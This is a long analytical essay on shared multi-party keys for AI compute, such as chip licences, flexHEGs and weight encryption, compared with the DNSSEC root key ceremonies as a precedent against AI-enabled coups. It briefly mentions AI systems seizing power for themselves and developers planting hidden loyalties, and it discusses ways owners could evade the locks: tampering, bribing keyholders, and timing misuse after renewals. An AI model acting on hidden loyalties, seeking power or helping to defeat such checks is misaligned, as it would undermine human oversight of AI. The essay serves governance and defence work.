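PTI cannot force a new root key on anyone's resolver, because the resolver's operator controls the machine. With an AI compute key, by contrast, the owner's chips would run, or run above some limit, only with a credential that somebody else could withhold. Since 2024, several papers have proposed dividing such credentials among multiple holders. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, there was still no prototype of this in April 2026, although AI chips already on sale contain some of the parts.

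### A coup with fewer helpers

The concern behind shared keys is that a few people in control of a very large AI cluster could use it to seize power or entrench power they already have. Until now, a coup has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to turn up for work and engineers to keep the networks running, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need for their cooperation.

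This might happen in several ways. The head of a government or a company could openly train systems to obey them above everyone else. A developer could build in a hidden loyalty that would remain after the army bought the system. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. A large cluster makes each of these more dangerous because it can run many copies of a system at once.

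If the cluster needed signatures from several independent people, its commander would again need other people's agreement to use it. This requirement might also help against AI systems that try to seize power for themselves, since someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the systems with a lot and could not use many people to watch them.

Chips are a convenient place for such a check. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, because large clusters are easy to detect, their use can be measured and few companies make the chips. The United Nations (2025) lists computing power among the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do.

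### A licence that runs out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed design for a chip that needs permission to run. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control something simple but essential, such as addition or the routing of data. The cycle has four steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes this to whoever issues licences.
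2. The issuer uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is good, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the next nonce will be different. They also can't save an allowance for later by switching the chip off, because the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power.

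The licence has to expire because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip whose owner has disconnected it. With an expiry date, the issuer can restrict the chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. Ansari describes a RAND design, known as offline licensing, in which an unlicensed chip still runs, but at 1% of its normal performance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips regularly report on their work and lose some functions if they get no confirmation that a report was received.

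### Adding more signatures

One person with the private key could issue all these licences, so Petrie recommends requiring a quorum of independent parties, mainly in case someone steals the key. Suppose a company, its regulator, an auditor and two foreign governments each hold a key, and each licence needs three signatures. The company asks for a week's licence for 100,000 chips. If three holders agree, the chips run for the week; otherwise they stop when the current licence runs out. The holders can't stop them sooner, so an operator planning a brief misuse of the chips would start just after a renewal.

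The chips could check the threshold in two ways. They could contain all five public keys and count the valid signatures, which would show who had agreed. But Petrie's design builds the keys permanently into the circuits, so existing chips could not accept a replacement for a holder who left. Alternatively, the five holders could have shares of one private key, and the chips would need only the matching public key. New holders could then receive new shares, but any three former holders who kept their old shares could still sign.

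The number of licences is a bigger difficulty. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The holders would have to approve licences in batches or by a general rule and leave a machine to issue them, and somebody would have to guard that machine.

The holders also need to know what they are approving. An operator secretly preparing a coup would look like any other customer when the licence came up for renewal. Approving each workload separately would be more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that whoever approves the work may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers might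 instead use zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about a training run without revealing anything else.

Even full access might not reveal what a user intends. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A shared key is therefore better suited to stopping an unusually large training run, or a cluster whose owner is already under suspicion, than to discovering a plot.

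### Chips, models and rules

Proposals for shared control involve three kinds of key, which are easy to confuse:

| Key | What it allows | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute key | Chips run, or run above a limit | Use of chips outside the scheme |
| Weight key | A machine decrypts a trained model | Use of an unencrypted copy, or training of another model |
| Rule key | Holders change the conditions that chips enforce | Misuse that the current rules allow |

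A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with them and enough chips can run it. Petrie and colleagues would encrypt the weights before they leave the chips that produced them, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. The keys would then be stored in machines, with no group of people using them. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working demonstration of a similar idea, in which a custodian leases a valuable model to an untrusted borrower, who runs it on their own equipment.

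A lease of that kind protects the custodian from the borrower, but it does not stop a custodian who wants to misuse the model, which is the case that matters for a coup. Preventing that would require several people to hold shares of the weight key, and no engineer could have an unencrypted copy left over from training.

The rule key is part of the most ambitious of these designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on them. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, which the holders of the rule keys could change. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

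### Who would hold the keys?

Sastry and colleagues discussed "multiparty control" of AI training in February 2024. They compared it with the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person, and called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists multiparty control among the features that chip-producing states could require under a "Secure Chips Agreement". The third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), works out the voting rules in the most detail.

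| Proposal | What the holders sign | Possible holders | How many must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Large workloads | Regulators, auditors or an international body | All |
| Belfield | The start of a frontier training run | The parties to the scheme | All |
| Petrie | Licences to run a chip | Domestic regulators or states | A quorum |
| Petrie and colleagues | Licences to run a chip, or particular actions | Governments | Any one, a majority or all |
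| Aarne and Petrie | Changes to the rules | Major states or blocs | All |

The fourth row contains two opposite policies. If five governments must all sign a licence, any one of them can shut the chips down. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only if all five refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest the second policy to prevent governments from abusing an off-switch, and it would do that well. But it would be almost useless against a coup, because the plotters would need only one friendly government, which might be their own. A scheme meant to prevent both abuse and coups needs a threshold between one and five signatures.

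Most of the proposed holders are states because most of the proposals concern treaties. States could check one another well, but they would be a poor check on a company whose government supports it, unless foreign states could also refuse. Sastry and colleagues suggest independent auditors, who would be the closest equivalent to the root's volunteers.

They also discuss a joint international laboratory, a "CERN for AI", where a country with safety concerns could withhold its next investment. This is a kind of veto, but it affects only future work. To control a cluster they had already paid for, members would also need something like a split key.

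### If the holders cannot agree

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for changing the rules makes refusal less damaging:

- Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
- Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chips then lock unless the owner has installed the next set.
- A majority of approvers can extend the current rules if they cannot all agree on new ones.

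Without the extension, any approver could threaten to lock every chip in the world. The threat would be worse from a state that had secretly bypassed the restrictions, because its own chips would keep running.

Making extensions too easy causes a different problem: if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then privately extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Another remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

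They also consider a voting system in which k of n votes can change the rules, and expect every major state to demand enough votes to block a change by itself. They give this number as n − k, but it should be n − k + 1.

Some people might want every approver to have a veto, because they believe such a powerful technology should advance only if all the major parties consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Approvers could then stop new training runs without turning off AI systems that people already depended on. This would be a sensible limit, but a plotter could still use an already finished model.

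### The hardware and laws of 2026

Ansari sorts twenty ways of governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness. Shared control of training runs is at the lowest level, "speculative". Open questions include how to choose and manage the key holders, what happens when one does not respond, and how much delay the signatures would add. Off-switches built into chips are one level higher, among mechanisms that are plausible but need research and have no working prototype.

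Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has several of the necessary parts. It contains secret keys added at the factory, checks that its firmware has a valid signature before starting, and can prove to another machine which software it is running. It also counts its own operations, though Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that the H100's protections did not yet cover work spread over several chips, but that Nvidia had suggested the next generation's would.

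The closest thing to a law on the subject is the US Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would require exporters to fit or apply a "chip security mechanism" to detect smuggling. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), location-checking software or periodic inspections would be enough. Either would help show where a chip is without giving anyone a key to it.

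The bill is one of three on chip exports that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. The last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed the package.

The argument over this modest requirement suggests how the industry might react to a compute key. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relates that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

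### Could the owner break the lock?

A compute key has to restrain someone who may own the building, employ the guards and have months to tamper with the chips. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways into the secure areas of ordinary processors. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs would probably not be good enough for use between rival states.

Petrie proposes using so many locks that breaking one gains an attacker little. An attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of security blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them, then repeat this on thousands of chips. He mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. He treats stopping a national government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal, and a coup from inside a government would fall into that category.

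Ansari argues that the hardware need not be unbreakable if inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it. This is reasonable for a treaty, because other countries can respond to a violation. It is less convincing for a coup, because the evidence may be useless once the coup has succeeded. The other holders would have to learn of the tampering within days, while they could still refuse the next licence.

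The locks would add little to a chip's cost. Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. A flexHEG enclosure would cost more, and Aarne and Petrie give the example that its cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's if rival blocs each supplied their own protective parts. Delay could be much more expensive. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s waited one day for a signature, it would waste about $13 million at the cloud price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used. Its owner would therefore press for long licences, which give the least protection.

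### What if the holders abuse their power?

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that multiparty control can spread power or concentrate it. It stops one actor from going ahead alone, but it also gives each veto holder enormous power over a technology that others want to use. Veto holders could demand money, protect a favoured company or block useful research. In a voting system, a large enough group of states could write rules that slow one rival's chips or models.

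The flexHEG reports offer two main replies. Chips could always allow some basic uses, such as work on small clusters or running models already approved as safe, so that a refusal could never shut down everything. Alternatively, states could use the hardware only to check one another's claims, with no power to stop a chip. The first reply is better here, because checking claims would expose some violations but would not physically prevent a commander from acting alone.

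Key holders could also join the plot. Requiring three signatures instead of one would add little protection if a president could dismiss the regulator, threaten the auditor and order the company to cooperate.

An attacker might prefer to destroy the keys. If every copy were lost, Petrie's chips would stop for good. He therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups far apart, but each backup must also be guarded.

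### Chips already sold

Petrie's off-switch would work only in future chips, because nobody can add thousands of circuits to an existing chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop broadly similar controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started in January 2027, shared keys would cover most of the important clusters sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, so people who expect AI to make a coup possible before then need something sooner.

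*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends working on offline licensing alongside flexHEGs. Petrie has also proposed a firmware off-switch. It would use the security hardware that chips already have, but a skilled attacker could defeat it more easily. For early flexHEG systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest ordinary locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals around existing machines.

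An even simpler version would enforce such rules through the software that runs a data centre, without changing the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that this is possible and that many cloud companies already use something similar. A company could set its cluster's control software to reject any job above a certain size without three signatures, including two from outsiders. Its own administrators could probably get around this, but they would have to do so knowingly, and colleagues might notice. The company could also learn how often outside holders are late, confused or unwilling before anyone builds the requirement permanently into a chip.

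## Which parts of the root key arrangement would work for AI compute keys?

Most of the routine parts of the root key arrangement, such as expiring signatures, filmed procedures, separate roles and vetted backups, would work for AI compute keys because they are useful whatever a key controls. But the rules that let PTI go ahead without its volunteers would have to change, because they would let the owner of an AI cluster ignore a keyholder's refusal to sign. Deciding whether to sign would be the main part of an AI keyholder's job, and the root offers little guidance on this because its crypto officers hardly ever face that decision.

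### Has anyone made this comparison?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI compute keys with the DNS root key. Writers on shared compute keys usually compare them to controls on nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon alone, and Ansari cites the two-person rule for launching one. Both are good precedents for splitting control, but everyone involved serves the same government, so the DNS root is a better precedent for bringing in outsiders.

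The closest discussion is by the technology news site BTW Media, which looks for parts of the root ceremonies that other internet registries could copy and doesn't mention AI. It picks out exact rehearsals, public evidence from witnesses, thresholds, and clearly defined stages for each change. It also distinguishes the ability to act from the judgement about whether to act. If all the cardholders follow the same mistaken script, they share the ability but add no judgement. This distinction matters much more for AI than for the root, where the script leaves very little to judge.

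Charles Mok has proposed ICANN itself as a possible model for AI governance. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* replies that ICANN's mandate is narrow and technical, and was never meant for governing content, data or digital markets. This is a good objection to putting ICANN in charge of AI, but a different organisation could still copy the key ceremony. The narrow mandate also helps explain why the ceremonies go so smoothly, since it leaves the officers little to argue about.

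CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* points out that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, while AI "has no root". A compute key would create one, because every licensed chip would depend on it. But chip owners would have less reason to stay with it. Anyone who abandons the DNS root risks no longer reaching the same sites as everybody else, while an unlicensed AI chip gives its owner the advantage that nobody can turn it off. CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* notes that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone today wants a single AI for the whole world.

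According to the same article, ICANN's steady income from domain names pays for open participation. A fee on compute licences could similarly pay for keyholders, as long as their income didn't depend on how many licences they approved.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares two standards bodies, the IETF, which is open to anyone, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops protocols for AI agents. A small number of industry representatives make the foundation's main decisions. If AI companies set up a compute key by themselves, they might well choose its holders in the same way.

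### The features one by one

| Feature of the root arrangement | Would it work for an AI compute key? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures expire unless renewed | Yes | Holders can stop a cluster by doing nothing |
| Scripted and filmed signing | Yes | Some information about the work would stay private |
| Two sites | Yes | The same holders should serve both |
| Separate roles | Yes | The cluster's owner should have none of them |
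| Vetted reserve | Yes | Reserves should stand in for absent holders, not for objectors |
| Staggered replacement | Yes | Nobody should be replaced during a dispute |
| The operator chooses the holders | Only if changed | Several outside bodies should choose them |
| The operator keeps the credentials | Only if changed | Holders should keep their own |
| Management can declare an emergency | Only if changed | Somebody independent should decide |
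| Both sites are in one country | Only if changed | Equipment and holders should be in several |
| Another operator can take over | Only if changed | Chips would need a way to accept a new public key |
| Signing a quarter in advance | No | It would give the owner months to ignore a refusal |
| Unpaid volunteers who attend once or twice a year | No | The work would be too frequent and too difficult |
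| Resolver operators can reject a new key | No | Chips would have the key built in |

Some features marked "yes" still need care. Alternating between two sites, as PTI does, would regularly test the equipment at both. But if each site had its own holders, as PTI's sites do, an owner refused by one group could ask the other. A single group for both sites, like the recovery key share holders, would be better.

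A reserve of vetted people gives the owner another way round a refusal. Suppose a licence needs five of seven holders and three refuse. The owner could get the fifth signature by having one objector replaced with a friendlier backup. Limiting replacements to one at a time would not prevent this. PTI's limit of one replacement per ceremony applies only to compulsory retirements, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) lists two new officers in California on the same day. A compute key would need a stricter rule that froze all replacements while a licence was in dispute.

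Filming would show that the holders had signed only the right licence, but it could also show who had refused. A root officer has little to fear from being seen to refuse, but someone who had just stopped a president's AI cluster might have more. If each holder had a share of one private key, the finished signature would not reveal whose shares had produced it. The cameras could then film the equipment while the holders decided in private whether to sign.

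BTW Media recommends rehearsals with planned failures, such as a wrong hash or a missing participant. Holders of a compute key would most need to rehearse refusing a licence. They could withhold one from a few real machines and check whether the chips stopped.

### Who should have the last word?

PTI can overcome almost any refusal by the root key's officers, because it chooses them, keeps their smartcards in its safes and can declare a disaster. Those powers are defensible because a missing signature would harm internet users everywhere. In an AI scheme, somebody other than the cluster's owner would have to hold them, or the shared key would do little to constrain the owner.

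The way holders are chosen is the easiest part to fix. Under a five-of-seven rule, any three holders can block a licence, so outside bodies would have to choose at least three to be sure of a veto. Seven different bodies could choose one holder each. The owner could be one of those bodies without much harm if it had no influence over the other six.

No building, company or government should be able to collect five working credentials for a compute key without the holders taking part, so holders should keep their own cards and keep their PINs secret. This is the opposite of IANA's rule that each site must hold everything needed to activate an HSM. Some holders would lose a card or forget a PIN, but a five-of-seven rule can tolerate two such losses while the holders arrange replacements.

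The emergency exception is harder, because there will be real emergencies. But people who seize power often begin by declaring one, so if the owner could invoke the exception, the key would fail in the situation it was meant for. BTW Media argues that whoever caused or concealed an incident should not be the only authority deciding whether it justifies emergency powers. For a compute key, an independent body could issue a three-day licence to run at reduced speed, which would keep essential services going without allowing much else.

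Such exceptions should also be rarer than at the root. PTI needed one in 2020 because somebody had to put physical cards into an HSM in a particular room. Holders of a compute key could sign from home, so a closed border would not stop them. But they would not be together in a room where each could see that nobody was forcing the others.

Letting chips always run a few basic workloads would reduce the need for exceptions. But Petrie and colleagues warn that approving a model permanently is risky, because its dangers may not become clear until long after its release.

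Having everything in one country would let that country's courts or police seize the signing equipment, and would make it hard to persuade other countries to accept the scheme. Ansari expects many states to reject a remote off-switch that gives one party so much leverage, and notes that proposals to share the power between jurisdictions exist only in outline. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the same idea to the hardware, with two rival blocs each supplying a security processor for every chip. The chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

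Foreign keyholders and foreign processors would help, but the cluster has to be in some country. That country's government could seize the chips and spend months trying to break the locks, whatever the keyholders decided. A government could also seize the root's HSMs, but resolver operators could respond by installing a different key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) also describes how the root could change operators. A successor to PTI would generate its own KSK on its own equipment and bring that equipment to a regular signing ceremony, where staff would add the new key to the root's key set. Most resolvers would then accept the key automatically after 30 days, and the successor would never need the old private key.

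This would not work with Petrie's off-switch, whose public keys are built permanently into the chip. A new licence issuer would have to take over the old private key, and the old issuer might have kept a copy. Chips could instead accept a new public key signed with the old private key. To stop someone who stole the old key from doing the same, chips could wait 30 days before accepting the new one, as resolvers do.

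### A harder job than comparing words

At a root ceremony, the officers check that a file is the one Verisign sent, and nobody asks whether Verisign should get a signature. The right decision would be much less obvious for an AI keyholder. For example, a government might request a one-month licence to train a system that plans police operations. One keyholder might expect the system to speed up responses to burglaries, while another might expect it to lead to the arrest of protesters, and both could be right.

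The holders might also need to see details that Sastry and colleagues note are commercially or personally sensitive. Outsiders can check whether a crypto officer approved the right file, but they could not check whether a compute keyholder had made a good decision without seeing the same confidential details.

Honest holders would sometimes approve a harmful request and sometimes refuse a harmless one. Suppose each holder independently had a 20% chance of recognising a well-disguised plot and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless request. Under a five-of-seven rule, they would block the plot only 15% of the time. If a harmless cluster needed a new licence every month, they would wrongly stop it about once every three years.

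Part of the problem is that the keyholders could not see what a cluster was doing. A saved copy of a false root signature proves that somebody misused the key, but computation inside a data centre leaves no such public evidence. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

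*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a more thorough check. An inspector would record a hash and a time for all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the owner would later have to show that the declared work matched those records. This is a little like comparing hashes at a root ceremony, but it would take place after the work had started. It could not reveal why somebody wanted the results, and it would not help with secret data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checks between rival states, treats undeclared sites as outside its scope.

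One proposal would make the decision much more like the root's. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests that industrial AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military connection, all sign once a week. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the holders would only have to decide whether the world's large AI clusters should keep running and would never have to judge a particular customer. Buterin wants to be able to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI seems about to cause a catastrophe.

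Buterin likes the all-or-nothing rule because it would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armed forces. But the rule would be a poor defence against a coup. To stop one general's cluster, the holders would have to stop every other large cluster too, including those of the general's opponents. They would hesitate for the same reason crypto officers would hesitate to let the root's signatures expire. Requiring all three signatures also means one lost key could stop every chip, much as one lost key ruined the cryptologists' election in 2025.

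A refusal does much less damage when each cluster has its own licence. It costs the owner money, and stopping the cluster may be what the scheme is for. This is the main reason AI keyholders should have a real veto even though PTI's volunteers should not. The argument is weaker for a cluster that runs hospital systems or payments, so a licence for established services should be harder to block than one for training a new model.

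Resolver operators can reject a new root key, which is another safeguard that AI compute keys would lack. The owner of a licensed chip could not remove its built-in key, and the people harmed by a misused AI system might not own any chips. Because the keyholders would be acting for people who could not reject a key themselves, bodies outside government and industry should choose some of the keyholders.

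The holders would also be much more valuable targets. At the cloud price Sastry and colleagues used, a 30-day licence for 100,000 H100s is worth about $400 million. An owner could offer five holders $5 million each for a total cost of about 6% of the licence's value.

Someone seeking power might be willing to take much bigger risks. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of a state deciding whether to break an AI treaty. Keeping to the treaty is worth 1 to the state, and losing the race that follows a violation is worth 0. Breaking the treaty is worthwhile if

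U × (1 − d) × w > 1

where U is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. In their example, U is 1.5 and d is 10%, so the state needs a chance of winning above 74%. If U were 10, it would need only 11%. The same calculation can be applied to a would-be dictator, who might easily value success at ten times an ordinary career. Forging DNS records can be very useful to a spy, but it offers nothing close to that.

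### A cluster with 30-day licences

Suppose a company's cluster runs on 30-day licences, and issuing each one requires five of seven key holders. The holders meet five days before the current licence ends.

If three of them refuse at a meeting, the cluster runs for five more days. If they discover a problem just after a meeting, the cluster can run for 35 more days, because the company already has the next licence. If they discover a problem at a random time, the cluster can run for 20 more days on average.

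If the holders signed three months of licences at once, as PTI does for the root, the longest delay would rise to 95 days and the average to 50. The root has a longer margin, since the last signature from ceremony 62 expires 151 days after the ceremony. That margin gives the root's operators time to repair a safe or find another officer, but a long delay in an AI cluster would give the owner time to finish whatever the holders had objected to.

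A custodian could limit the damage by keeping the second and third licences and either releasing each five days before it starts or destroying it if three holders object. PTI held back later signatures in a similar way during the pandemic, although its rules give the officers no right to cancel them. The single-use random numbers in Petrie's design make signing in advance harder, but a single licence with three months' allowance would cause the same problem.

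| Arrangement | Shortest time until the cluster stops | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day licences, signed one at a time | 5 days | 35 days |
| Three 30-day licences signed together | 5 days | 95 days |
| The same, but a custodian keeps the second and third | 5 days | 35 days |
| Weekly licences, signed one day early | 1 day | 8 days |
| The company can use one objector's card, and the other four holders agree | Never stops | Never stops |

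As the last row shows, access to the cards matters more than any of the dates. If four holders agree and three refuse, the company needs only one more card. If one objector's card were in the company's safe, with a PIN that everyone knows, the company could keep the cluster running indefinitely. If all seven refused, the company would need five cards. Keeping most of the cards out of the company's reach would therefore protect a unanimous refusal, but protecting a refusal by only three holders would require keeping all seven out of reach.

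Whether 35 days is short enough depends on what the company is doing. A six-month training run needs several renewals, and the holders could stop it at any of them. A coup might take only a week. If it began at a random point in the signing cycle, a 30-day licence would run out within that week only about one time in 15, even if the holders discovered the coup on its first day. A weekly licence signed a day early would run out in time six times out of seven. But even with a weekly licence, plotters who could choose when to start would begin just after a signing and have eight days.

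Aarne and Petrie also consider whether an actor could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours. In April 2025 they did not find this plausible. If it became plausible, no licence that people renew by hand would expire soon enough to stop them.

Shorter licences would also mean more work for the holders. Each would sign eight or nine times a year on average with monthly licences and about 37 times with weekly ones, while a crypto officer attends one or two ceremonies a year. Weekly signing would have to be remote, and somebody would have to pay the holders for their time.

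### How far does the precedent reach?

Supporters of shared compute keys can cite the DNSSEC root key as good evidence that such schemes can work. Unpaid volunteers from many countries have helped to run it since 2010, for little more than the cost of flights and hotels. The system has also had to deal with problems that any shared key would face, including a jammed safe, the death of someone who held a share of the key, and a supplier that stopped making the hardware.

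The root key volunteers have had an easy job, and PTI could sign without them when they were unable to travel. Holders of AI compute keys with a real veto would have a harder job and no such backup. Sixteen years of root key ceremonies are therefore good evidence that an organisation can keep a shared key in regular use, but poor evidence of how holders would behave if they disagreed over something important.

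Sceptics can add that no powerful adversary is known to have tried to steal the KSK or pressure its holders. An intelligence agency that wanted to forge DNS records would have easier targets, such as the ZSK or the company that runs a particular domain. The lack of known attacks may therefore mean only that nobody thought the KSK was worth the trouble, whereas a compute key for a large cluster would be worth attacking.

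Supporters can reply that a compute key would be useful even if a determined government could eventually get its way. The commander of a cluster, who could otherwise act without asking anybody, would have to persuade, bribe or threaten enough holders to get five signatures, and any of those holders might go to the press.

I would side with the sceptics on capture.

The root's history does not show that seven people could resist a government that badly wanted to use a cluster. A company could gather some evidence by putting a small test cluster under a shared key and hiring a team to trick, impersonate and try to bribe the key holders, without telling the holders when to expect these attempts.

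The root key precedent would also apply more closely if AI keyholders had a narrower question to answer. They could check whether the owner had passed the safety tests required by law and whether inspectors had found any tampering, rather than judge whether a use was good. They could do this from documents, much as crypto officers compare a hash, and outsiders could check many of their answers. The drawback is that an owner plotting something harmful would still get the licence if the paperwork was in order.
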